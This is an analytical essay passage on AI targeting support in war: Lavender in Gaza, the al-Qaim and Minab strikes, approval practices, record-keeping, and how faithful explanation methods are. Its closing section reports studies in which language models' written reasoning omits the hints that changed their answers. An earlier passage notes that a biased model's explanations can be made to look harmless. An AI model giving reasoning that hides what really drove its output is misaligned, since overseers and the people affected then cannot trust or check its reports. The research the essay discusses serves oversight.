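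The commander cannot determine by arithmetic whether six is excessive. According to the Asser Institute (2023), Taylor Woodcock concluded that decision-support systems cannot currently make the contextual and qualitative judgments that proportionality requires. Sullivan adds that military advantage changes as the war does, and he quotes Germany's official view that it cannot be calculated in the abstract.

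Dorsey is more worried about how numbers affect the people who read them. In 2011, American forces introduced "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", the numbers of expected civilian deaths above which a commander had to ask a superior for approval. They were meant to prompt more scrutiny of the worst cases. But people tend to stay close to a figure they start from, which psychologists call anchoring, and Dorsey argues that such a limit can start to look like an allowance. The Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine by 2018. An opaque system can have a similar effect by ranking one target first, or by showing a commander a few options but not how many others there were.

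Dorsey's evidence for these effects comes partly from other fields, including a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after getting used to computer assistance. It does not show how often commanders defer to targeting software, but it gives an army reason to design the approval stage so that officers have time to disagree. Dorsey recommends building in points at which somebody must stop and make the legal judgment.

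### Thirty-seven thousand names

The fullest public account of approval in practice concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly scored the people of Gaza. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham, draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) could not verify their claims. *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) presents the same testimony in the Guardian, but Abraham had shared it with the paper, so this is not independent confirmation.

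In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Before approving such a strike, an officer had to complete what the army called "incrimination", which meant cross-checking the evidence that the man was a senior member, finding out where he lived, and establishing when he was at home. Staff could do this for a few dozen people. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of the group's military wing as this kind of target, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who they were.

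The army used Lavender, which four of the officers said had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that this was the peak and that the number changed depending on the threshold the army set.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the system for general use. After that, the sources said, officers had in effect to treat the system's selections as orders, and nobody required them to ask why it had chosen someone or to look at the underlying intelligence. The figure of 20 seconds comes from B., who was describing his own practice. He could check the target's sex by listening to a voice, and a woman's voice suggested a mistake because the armed wings have no women.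 He handled dozens of targets a day and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval."

The accuracy check measured the figure an approver needs, which is the share of marked people who were correctly marked. But a sample of 300, for example, would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so between roughly 2,600 and 4,800 of 37,000 people would be wrongly marked. The staff were also checking affiliation with Hamas, and one officer asked whether this included a man who had left the group, or who helped it without drawing a salary. B. said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold. A sample drawn at one threshold does not show how accurate the system is at a lower one, where it would mark more police officers and civil defence workers.

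The lower threshold also affects what an approver could honestly tell someone killed on such a day. The army struck him then, and not a week earlier, partly because it had run out of other people to bomb, which explains the timing of the strike but does not justify killing him.

B. still defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Grief and anger can cause serious errors, and an officer who examined each file in a rage might approve more wrongful strikes than the machine proposed. His point is a good argument against assuming that any human check is an improvement, but it is not a reason to attack a particular man. It also does not explain why the choice had to be between the machine and an enraged soldier, when the army's own older procedure was another possibility.

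The IDF rejects most of this account. It maintains that its tools only help analysts, who must verify each target independently. In its reply to the Guardian, it denied using any artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It said the "system" was "simply a database" and not a list of confirmed targets. It also said that commanders assess proportionality separately for each strike, based on the information available beforehand.

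The accounts may differ partly because the IDF cites its directives while the officers describe what people did, and staff can ignore directives. But the accounts contradict each other on whether Israel had a system that predicts membership. Footage that +972 obtained of a 2023 lecture in Tel Aviv gives the officers some support on this point. In it, the commander of a military data science centre described a system that rates Palestinians by their similarity to known militants. He said that staff then set the threshold, and that people of "flesh and blood" make the final decisions.

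Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) locates the ethical and legal issue in what happens after the machine's initial screening. It suggests that the tool could have served as a kind of specialised search engine if enough analysts had examined each of the 37,000 people. The dispute between the IDF and the Israeli officers is therefore about premise 4. If the IDF's account is right, analysts found independent grounds, and the approver could have stated them or asked for them. If the officers' account is right, the approver knew that the target was male, which was also true of about a million other people in Gaza.

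Approvers in B.'s position may not deserve most of the blame. Simpson, who co-wrote the dam and bridge comparisons, imagines a sailor who must hold down a button while a system shoots at 1,000 incoming drones in five seconds. She is officially responsible for every shot but has no real chance to judge any of them. Simpson calls it exploitative to put someone in that position so that she can take the blame. B. had more time than the sailor, but his superiors had told him how to use it.

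### The move nobody would have played

The sailor appears in Simpson, *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, which contains a more ambitious challenge to the idea that commanders must be able to defend what they approve. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played five games of the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished the commentators. The European champion Fan Hui said that humans never play such a move, because it is bad. AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would have played the move, which turned out to win the game.

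Simpson expects military decision-support systems to show what he calls "unpredictable brilliance". He imagines one that recommends sending a tank into a town where any trained officer would send infantry on foot. The system may have inferred that the enemy has no infantry nearby and that only a tank can reach a vital bridge in time, but the commander cannot see this. If she follows her own judgment, she can defend the decision by the "accepted canons of military decision-making wisdom", though she may lose a decisive advantage. If she follows the system, she can rely only on its general record.

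The recommendations most useful to a commander are those she would not have thought of herself, which are also the hardest for her to defend. If an army let commanders accept only what they could explain, it would mainly get faster versions of its existing ideas from its software. Simpson thinks that responsibility will therefore move from commanders to the institutions that test and authorise the systems. Patients may refuse a treatment that nobody can explain to them, since the risk is theirs to take, but in his view commanders have no such freedom. He thinks they have a duty to follow a system if the army knows it will achieve the army's objectives better, with the least risk to its own people and to civilians.

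This argument is strong when applied to tanks. Whatever route a tank takes, its crew can see the enemy soldiers they fire at and could tell each of them why he was a target. The commander must justify the plan to her own side, who bear most of its risk and have accepted a duty to obey. But when the surprising recommendation is to kill a named man, she cannot defend the claim that he may be killed at all. He has not agreed to anything, and the question is whether he is a fighter, not whether the tactics are sound.

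Surprise also means something different here. A name surprises an officer when the ordinary evidence gives her no reason to suspect the man, which is very close to the doubt that Article 50 tells her to resolve in his favour. Simpson could reply that ordinary evidence misses well-hidden fighters, so a system that found only obvious ones would be of little use. That is true, and it is why Israel wanted a system that could find hidden fighters. It shows that a surprising name may be worth pursuing.

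Go also has rules that settle who won, whereas Simpson admits in a note that a commander can never learn how the plan she rejected would have gone. An army that kills a man on a surprising recommendation may not even learn whether he was a fighter, especially if it then counts him as one because the system chose him. Move 37 was also explained later, when Fan Hui described how it connected all the stones AlphaGo had already played. He found that reason by studying the board after seeing the move.

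### Three versions of the strike

Suppose first that the officer approves the strike on the score alone, as in the original case. She can tell the man that a tested system flagged him, and a colleague can ask about the test, but neither can say anything else about him. If a drone was free and he was likely to stay in the district, she has also failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. In this version her approval only provides someone to blame, and Premise 4 holds.

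A commander might say that she had no time. An Israeli officer told +972 that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target", and the then commander of the intelligence unit 8200, writing under a pen name, had called human staff a "bottleneck" in producing targets. Sometimes the enemy creates the time pressure, as when a rocket crew is about to fire, but then she can usually see what they are doing and needs no score. When an army tracks a man to his house and bombs him there at night, the shortage of time comes largely from how many people the army has decided to attack. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the evidence points to more concern with speed than with accuracy. If the duty to do everything "feasible" to verify a target requires only the checking possible at the pace an army has chosen, an army could abolish the duty by generating names faster.

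In the second version, the officer has independent grounds before the model produces its score. An informer has described the man's role in a mortar team, and a photograph shows him with the weapon. She would have approved the strike without the software, and her reason is that he fires mortars at her soldiers. The score of 0.92 has no part in the justification, so nobody needs to know how the model arrived at it. The objection therefore does not apply to this strike, even though the file contains an opaque recommendation. If the informer's report had been too weak by itself and she had relied on the score to make up the difference, she could not fully explain her case. She should then be able to say how much of it depends on the score.

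The third version is the most useful for armies and the easiest to abuse. The score comes first and prompts a search. A drone crew watches the man for three days and sees him take rockets from a cellar to a launching site. The officer can now tell him, "We saw you carrying rockets on Tuesday." The crew was watching him because of the score, but the rockets justify the attack, just as the televisions in the lorry justify an arrest no matter who made the call. The reason is the officer's own, although she would never have found it without the model. Premise 4, that she lacks such grounds, therefore does not apply.

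This holds only if the search could have found nothing. If the staff look for ten suspicious signs, such as a late-night visitor or a covered van, and each appears by chance and independently in 5% of civilians, about 40% of civilians will show at least one. Among the 9,700 civilians flagged in the invented city, that is nearly 3,900 people about whom an analyst could write something incriminating. Deciding beforehand what would count keeps the staff from searching until they find a pretext.

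A commander must also take into account a search that finds nothing. If the drone crew in the invented city watch a flagged man and do not see him go to the arms store, the chance that he is a fighter falls from 73.6% to about 59%. An officer who still orders the strike because the score was high has attacked a man against whom the evidence has weakened since she started looking.

In a large headquarters, a commander will seldom check the intelligence herself, and she does not have to. Armies have always relied on analysts, and she can adopt their grounds as her own by reading them and deciding that they are good enough. She needs to know what was observed, when and where, and have some idea of what else it might mean. If the staff give her only a box marked "verified", she is relying on a conclusion without knowing its basis, as she would be with an opaque targeting recommendation, although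 she can ask the staff for their reasons.

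## What investigators and families can learn afterwards

An investigation can show whether the officer in the invented case had good reason to believe the man was a fighter and, if he was a plumber, how the army came to kill him. It cannot give her grounds she lacked when she approved the strike. If soldiers find a notebook a month later that proves he was a fighter, she was right, as the sentry was, but the notebook doesn't show that she had good reason to think so. The man's brother, who has the strongest interest in the answers, usually has the least power to get them.

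### What the law requires after a strike

The laws of war oblige states to investigate suspected war crimes. An honest mistake about a target is not a war crime, so an army that believes it made one may see no need for a criminal inquiry, although without an inquiry it can hardly know that the mistake was honest. The law gives families even less. Additional Protocol I recognises "the right of families to know the fate of their relatives", which mainly concerns missing people and unmarked graves. This right can help a mother find out that her son is dead and where he is buried, but it doesn't oblige anyone to tell her why the army attacked him.

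The Israeli Supreme Court came closer to requiring reasons in December 2006, when it ruled on a petition by two human rights organisations to declare illegal Israel's policy of killing members of Palestinian armed groups. Aharon Barak, the court's retired president, wrote in the main opinion that the lawfulness of each killing depended on several conditions. The army needs well-founded information about a civilian's part in the fighting before it attacks him, and it may not kill him if it can use less harmful means, such as arrest. Afterwards it must conduct a thorough and independent investigation into "the precision of the identification of the target" and the circumstances of the attack. In appropriate cases it should compensate innocent civilians.

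Under this ruling, an investigation can start without anyone suspecting a crime. The investigator has to ask whether the army identified the right person, which is also what the plumber's brother wants to know. If the army relied on a model's score to identify him, she could still establish that he was a plumber by interviewing his neighbours and customers. But she could not find out why the model flagged him, so she could not tell the army who else it might mistake for a fighter.

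Even a thorough investigation can come too late. In July 2002 the Israeli air force dropped a one-tonne bomb on the Gaza house of Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, killing him, his wife, his daughter and several neighbours. An Israeli commission blamed the civilian deaths on faulty intelligence assessments, but it did not report until February 2011.

The European Court of Human Rights considered the duty to investigate in *Hanan v. Germany* (2021). In September 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan called in an American air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen and that were stuck in the Kunduz river. The bombs killed many people, including Abdul Hanan's two sons, aged eight and twelve. The court held that Germany had a duty to investigate these deaths even though they happened abroad during active hostilities, partly because only Germany could prosecute its soldiers for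 crimes there. It found unanimously that Germany had done so.

The German prosecutor had closed the case on the ground that the colonel was convinced only insurgents were at the tankers. The judges accepted this conclusion because evidence other than his own word supported it. Investigators had recordings of the radio traffic with the pilots and thermal images from the aircraft, and an informant had repeatedly told the Germans that no civilians were present.

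The judgment shows the value of recordings that nobody can alter, but also how little an inquiry into a commander's beliefs may tell a family. Suppose the officer in the invented case says she believed the man was a fighter because the system gave him a score of 0.92. The prosecutor finds that score in the log and closes the case. The model's opacity would not hinder him, because he only needed to know what she had seen and believed, but it would hinder an investigator who had to answer Barak's question about how the army identified its target.

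Germany also paid bereaved families $5,000 each without accepting any legal obligation, and its courts rejected claims that compensation was legally owed. Lawyers call such payments *ex gratia*, meaning made as a favour. They can matter a great deal to a family that has lost its main earner, but payment alone leaves the family not knowing whether the army regards the death as a mistake or as acceptable.

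An army could pay without first finding anyone at fault, just as the drug company in Simpson and Müller's example might owe Andy money even though it was right to sell the drug. If the army paid every civilian family this way, it would have less reason to hide its mistakes, since admitting one would not increase what it had to pay.

### A student in al-Qaim

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that had killed three American troops in Jordan. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in the Iraqi border town of al-Qaim, heard noise overhead and stepped out of his house. A missile destroyed the parked car beside him and killed him. His family needed two days to gather his remains. His brother Anmar, a nurse, described this to Airwars and The Independent, which investigated the death together and published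 *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) and *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (The Independent, 2026).

At the time, American officials said they had chosen the targets carefully and on "clear evidence" of links to attacks on American personnel. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Project Maven's algorithms had helped find the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. She was describing the operation as a whole, so her remarks do not establish that the software flagged the car.

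It was not immediately clear who had died. The Iraqi government's spokesman counted 16 dead, including civilians. Airwars estimated that up to three civilians had died. Most of its sources described al-Rawi as a civilian, but one Facebook post listed him among a militia brigade's dead, so Airwars included him only in its highest estimate. In late 2024 the American military concluded that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. In a report the following July, the Pentagon acknowledged only one, an adult man.

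Between those two reports, on 29 January 2025, the head of the US Air Force signed a two-line letter to al-Rawi's elder brother. It offered condolences and "our deepest sympathies", but gave no account of the strike or of what would happen next. The family say they received no payment from the American military, and Central Command declined to comment on this. The Iraqi Red Crescent offered them 250,000 dinars, about £141, towards repairs to their home.

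The army may have had a good justification to offer a bystander's family. Residents told Reuters that armed groups were storing large quantities of weapons in the neighbourhood, and American forces attributed some of the damage to a secondary explosion. But nobody told al-Rawi's family what the missile was aimed at, or what the Americans thought the car was.

In 2026 Airwars and The Independent asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that there had been a comprehensive internal investigation and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process." The command then said, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

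Both statements could be true, although they seem to contradict each other. If investigators never record which software helped choose a target, their file will show no sign of AI even if someone used it. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target. The first statement may therefore have described the file accurately, but it gave the family no information about the strike.

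Jessica Dorsey, the legal scholar who warned about commanders anchoring on numbers, argued in The Independent that the second statement implies the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments and cannot trace the intelligence behind them. She may be right, but a spokesperson's answer to journalists cannot establish that. The records may be in a classified system that the press office did not search or could not discuss, and in either case the family still has no answer.

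Central Command also told The Independent that it had found no errors in its analysts' vetting or in the estimate of civilian harm, and that its forces had followed all the rules of engagement. If so, the strike killed al-Rawi even though the procedure worked as intended. This might be lawful, since the law accepts some civilian deaths, but the military would then need to be able to explain what it had expected to gain from the strike.

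Anmar asked for "some sort of recognition and apology". Knowing which software the Americans used could help him learn the rest of the story, even if he doesn't care much about the software itself. If computer vision had picked out the car, there might be an image with a box drawn around it and a label such as "rocket launcher". Someone who lived in the street could say whose car it was and what it was carrying.

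### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and its grounds. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports the local prosecutor's final toll of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, the unborn child of one of them, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among more than 150 dead. A UN fact-finding mission also put the total above 150, with about 120 children, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*. Iranian officials had earlier claimed between 168 and 180 deaths, but a journalist told Fox News that nobody outside the regime had confirmed those figures.

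Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation, for which more than two dozen current and former American officials spoke anonymously. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises it in detail. The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the rest of the base. Commercial satellite images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

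An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database the military uses to develop targets. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that staff reviewed the building again in later years without updating that database. In 2026 the database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility. Staff entered this listing into Maven along with other possible targets, and the school was among those recommended for the first day.

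Several checks might have caught the error. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first assault left little time to finalise targets, and American forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Berliner Zeitung reports that staff had days to do work for which they had previously had weeks or months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's staff for limiting civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. These specialists map where civilians live and work and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. None of them reviewed the Minab site. The rules did not require them to, so the cuts may not have been decisive, but one person could hardly have reviewed 1,000 targets.

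Investigators also found that some of Central Command's staff had relied too much on Maven because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Officials could not say why the staff expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the company has since added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target, and they have already found some anomalies. This suggests that a check like the one the staff were counting on was technically possible and that nobody had made sure it existed, though it does not show that Maven failed to do something it was supposed to do.

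Others blame people. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government remained primarily responsible for the quality of the data. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from heise online, describes an analysis that points to outdated data. Contrary to early reports, according to the article, a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. The site also went through analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. These accounts are compatible with overreliance on Maven, because trusting software to do a check it does not do is a human mistake. An investigator would need to know who told the staff what Maven could do.

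The UN mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a strike on the town of Lamerd. Hindustan Times notes that the mission's report is not binding. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. On Minab, the mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council, which appointed the mission, had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

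Without access to Maven's model, the mission could still ask whether the Americans had checked if a building with a football pitch and a playground was a school. An inquiry into a wrongly scored person would be much harder, because satellite images don't show that a man works as a plumber.

### What the Pentagon has disclosed

In March, Hegseth promised to find out the truth about Minab and share it. That month, the New York Times reported, from leaks, that investigators had already traced the error to outdated intelligence. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) treated this as an official admission, but there had not been one. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with American forces. In July, President Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody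 would ever be able to say what had happened.

Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation into the Iran school strike had been almost complete for several months. Bloomberg's October 2026 story, carried by The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, reports that advisers to Hegseth had told Pentagon staff to expect no release before the elections on 3 November. The Pentagon's official position was that the investigation was still going on. The report was still unpublished nine months after the war began, according to The Atlantic's findings, which appear in Wattan News Agency's *أسرار حرب إيران*.

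Members of Congress have tried to force the release of the final report. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give it to the armed services committee within 30 days of its completion. But if the Pentagon can keep describing the investigation as unfinished, the 30 days never start. The families in Minab might still learn nothing from a report sent to a committee.

The leaks also leave a contradiction that only the full report could resolve. The New York Times reported in June that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite images in which the school did not appear. Images of that age would date from about 2019, but commercial images from 2018 already show the playground. The staff may have misread their images, in which case they needed better analysts, or the images may have been older than the newspaper reported, in which case they needed a rule about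 the age of images.

### What hid the reasons

The public evidence does not show that the AI model's opaque inner workings hid the reasons for killing al-Rawi or the children of Minab.

At Minab, the basic reason for the strike was a database entry that listed the building as belonging to the Revolutionary Guards. The entry was false, but anyone could understand it, and any parent could have refuted it. The Pentagon could give the families an apology and a detailed excuse today, and the main obstacle is its decision to keep the findings secret. Opacity may still hide a smaller part of the story, such as why Maven put this site among the first day's targets.

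In al-Rawi's case, nobody outside the military knows whether there was a target recommendation. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the army has no record of how it chose the target, as Central Command's second statement suggests, or has a record and is keeping it secret. The same secrecy prevents them from working out how many of the Somali strikes used Maven.

These cases therefore support the reasons-giving objection less than they may seem to. An objector could reply that cases in which the model's opacity hides the reason are unlikely to become public. Outsiders could discover the Minab error because the building was visibly a school. When a model wrongly flags a man because of his phone calls, his relatives may never learn that software was involved, and the army may record him as a fighter. This is a fair point, but it cannot show how many hidden cases there are.

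In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, an American law professor who has worked as a government lawyer on national security, describes this combination, in which governments put systems that are hard to understand inside national security agencies that are hard to see into. Someone who wants an explanation may have to get past official secrecy before she can find out whether the model is also opaque. Getting past the secrecy would probably be enough for Minab, but not for the invented case, because the officer's own staff don't know what produced the score.

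Deeks argued earlier, in *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), that giving reasons can be useful even if the public never hears them. An official who has to write down her reasons for a few colleagues may notice that they are weak, and so may the colleagues. Her memo also gives a later inspector or congressional committee something to test. This fits the modest reading of premise 2, which requires only grounds that a colleague could reject. But the readers of a secret memo may share its author's assumptions, and they have little to test if it contains only "the system flagged him at 0.92".

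Secrecy is sometimes justified because enemies adapt to targeting rules they know about, and an informant named in a file might be killed if it were released. But an army can remove the dangerous details from a report. Iran already knows that the building in Minab was a school, so telling the pupils' parents about the outdated database entry would reveal a weakness in American record-keeping, which Bloomberg has already described, but nothing about where Iran's forces are vulnerable.

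### Records that would let someone reconstruct a recommendation

To reconstruct a target recommendation, an investigator has to know what the approver saw at the time and what data and model the system had. The army must save most of this before or during the strike, because data and models change.

| Record | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|
| A copy of the model and the threshold in force that day | Whether the same data still produce the same score, and whether a change in the threshold put the person on the list |
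| The input data, with the source and date of each item | Whether an image or database entry was out of date |
| A capture of the approver's screen | What she knew, and which doubts or alternatives she never saw |
| A time-stamped history of the target | Whether a person or the software proposed it first, and how long the approver took |
| Every search about the target, including those that found nothing | Whether staff looked for independent grounds, and whether they ignored contrary evidence |
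| The approver's grounds, which she writes before the strike | Whether she had any reason beyond the score |
| Test results and staff training materials | Whether it was reasonable to rely on the system, and what staff believed it could do |
| A strike number that links the file to a time and place | Which file concerns which death |

If the army had kept a target history and strike number for each attack in February 2024, Central Command could have told al-Rawi's family whether software had proposed the target. According to Airwars, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven, now puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. Keeping such a notice with the target file may solve part of the problem.

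The decisive records at Minab existed, but in separate places. Saving a copy of everything Maven used would not have preserved the analyst's 2019 note, because the note never reached the target database. Investigators must therefore be able to search other systems for what else the army knew. A search before the strike would have been far more valuable.

The history of a target also matters because the order of events can decide whether a strike was justified. If a drone crew saw a man carrying rockets at noon, an officer who approved the strike at one o'clock may have relied on that sighting, but she could not have if she approved it at eleven that morning. Without the times, an investigator who finds both the sighting and the approval in the file may credit her with evidence she did not have.

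Writing reasons would take considerable time during a fast campaign, and commanders may object to it. If an approver spent two minutes writing her grounds for each target, 1,000 targets would take about 33 hours, or nearly seven hours each for five officers. But machines can log the data, times and screens automatically, so the officer's only extra work is to write what she knows about the person she is about to kill. An army could also save time by letting software draft her reasons, though an investigator would then have to ask whether they were hers.

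A soldier who knows that an investigator will read her notes may write them to protect herself. Automatic logs help, particularly if someone outside the unit that orders the strikes keeps them. In the Kunduz case, the judges trusted the radio recordings and thermal images more than they would have trusted the colonel's word alone. An army may also be reluctant to create evidence against itself. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring the records and treating a missing file as a reason for suspicion.

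Even complete records would not remove a model's opacity. An engineer could run the saved version on the plumber's data and get 0.92 again, then delete the Thursday drive and see whether the score fell. A drop might point to a cause, but when a model combines hundreds of features, deleting a different one might also lower the score. The records would show exactly what the officer knew, which is enough to judge her conduct, but perhaps not why the model picked the plumber.

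Families also need a way to use records that the army will not show them. British courts sometimes appoint a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who examines secret evidence for someone who may not see it, and who generally cannot discuss it with that person afterwards. A similar lawyer could represent the relatives of people killed in air strikes and at least tell them whether a reason existed. She would probably find the database entry and the analyst's note in the Minab file. The plumber's file would give her the date, the threshold, the score and the name of the officer who accepted it.

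## Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Suppose the army buys an add-on that displays reasons with every score. The officer opens the man's entry and sees 0.92 and, below it, "drives the same road every Thursday; often switches off his phone." She now has something to tell him that he could answer. But the add-on works out these reasons after the model has produced the score, and they may have little to do with what raised it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it identifies what actually produced the output. The officer needs a faithful explanation to guide her search for independent grounds.

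### Dividing up a score

Feature attribution divides a score among the facts that went into it. SHAP, a widely used method, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a game's winnings among cooperating players. For simplicity, suppose the model uses only two facts about the man, and an engineer runs it with and without each.

| Facts in the man's record | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
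| Thursday drive only | 0.20 |
| Phone habit only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.92 |

The drive and the phone habit together raise the man's score by 0.82. The software adds them in each possible order and averages what each one contributes. The drive adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.62 if it comes second, so its share is 0.36. The phone habit adds 0.20 or 0.72, so its share is 0.46. The officer can truthfully tell the man that, by this method, the drive accounts for 0.36 of the rise in his score, but she cannot tell him that the drive is suspicious, because the figure describes the model and not the people who use the road. The shares also don't show that neither habit alone would have brought him near the threshold of 0.90.

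A real model may use hundreds of facts, and the engineer cannot simply leave some out. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes a version of SHAP that replaces an "absent" fact with values from other people's records. This can create people who could not exist, such as a man who spent Thursday at home while his phone connected to masts all along the road. The model's scores for such people mean little. The paper cites earlier work showing that an adversary can make a biased model's explanations look harmless, as long as the model behaves well on these artificial cases. A contractor whose model picked people by their home district could hide this from the army in the same way.

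Explanations given in good faith are often unfaithful to the model too. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and another method, LIME, on sets of models that predict about equally well. On Californian housing data, both methods had a violation rate of 6% on its faithfulness test. On wine data, which describe each bottle by 11 correlated chemical measurements, the rates were 26% for SHAP and 20% for LIME. A second score, on which random explanations get about 0, fell from 0.63 and 0.71 for the housing data to 0.29 and 0.31 for the wine data. Phone records probably resemble the wine data more than the housing data, because they also contain correlated measurements, such as how often a man visits his brother and how often he phones him.

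The methods also disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median correlation between their rankings was below 0.5. It adds that many of these methods calculate different quantities and so should not be expected to agree. The Thursday drive could therefore come first on one list and fifth on another even if both were calculated correctly, and the officer would have no single list to give the man.

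*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's rankings with the measured effects of altering features inside language models, and most of the associations disappeared after statistical correction. The paper also warns that deleting one feature can spread the change thinly over many others, so a feature may matter even when deleting it has no detectable effect. The experiment's setting is very different from the analysis of phone records, but an engineer who deletes the Thursday drive and sees no change in the score should hesitate before telling the officer that the drive played no part.

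### Copies, what-ifs and readable models

LIME explains a man's score by making thousands of altered copies of his record, running the targeting model on them all, and fitting a simpler model, a short weighted sum, that gives similar scores for people very like him. The officer could truthfully say, "For records close to yours, more Thursday drives mean a higher score." But the copies are random, and someone has to choose how many facts the sum may use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists instability among LIME's drawbacks. If the officer reran LIME on the same record and the second reason changed, the change would come from LIME rather than from anything about the man.

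A stand-in can also copy the whole model, like the simpler rule-based one that Vredenburgh suggests for civilian life. But *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that different kinds of model can agree in their predictions while SHAP attributes those predictions to different facts, so the stand-in's reasons may not be the original model's. Similarly, two sentries may stop the same man, one because of his coat and the other because of his walk. An army that wants to give people the simple model's reasons should use that model to choose the targets.

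An army could use a model built to be readable, such as a scorecard that gives a man 40 points for calling a known commander and 30 for visiting an arms store. An officer can then explain exactly how the man's points added up, and the explanation is faithful because it is the calculation itself. The score may still be a bad reason to kill him, just as being a young man near a canal would be. The scorecard is also not fully readable if one of its items is "voice matches a known fighter" and a neural network does the matching.

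Counterfactual explanations describe what would have changed the result. In the two-fact example, the man's score would have been 0.30 without the drive and 0.20 with his phone left on. Both statements are true, and whoever designed the screen decides which one the officer sees. Both also describe changes to the man's record. Suppose the screen displays "had he not met X, the score would have been 0.41." The man would take this to be about his life, but the software has tested only his data, probably by deleting the meeting and leaving everything else in place. If he had never met X, he would not have driven to X's street or phoned ahead to say he was late, so his score might have been far lower.

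Telling a plumber "If you had skipped that drive, we would not have bombed you" would be horrible, and it would not justify bombing him. Before the strike, though, the same fact is useful because a colleague can ask who else drives down that road and why. A faithful explanation shows roughly what kind of thing the model responds to, as everyone already knows for a tracker dog. If an army has such an explanation, premise 3 no longer holds, and the question becomes whether the drive is any reason to think the man is a fighter.

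### What a language model writes

Suppose the army replaces its scoring model with a language model, which reads each man's file, writes out its reasoning in ordinary sentences and ends with a recommendation. The recommendation may be influenced by things the reasoning leaves out, even though the reasoning looks like the best explanation of all because it comes first and can influence the answer.

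Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones by asking it a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. When the model switches to that answer, the hint has evidently had an effect, so they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models became more likely to choose option A when A was the right answer in all their worked examples, and that the written reasoning did not mention this. In a 2025 test by Anthropic researchers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

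Both of those models are old, and later findings are more mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models, which write long working notes before they answer, are substantially more faithful than other models, although that study tried only one kind of hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports results from 12 reasoning models and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in their working notes in 87.5% of cases, but in the answers that users see in only 28.6%. An army that saved only the answers would lose most of this evidence.

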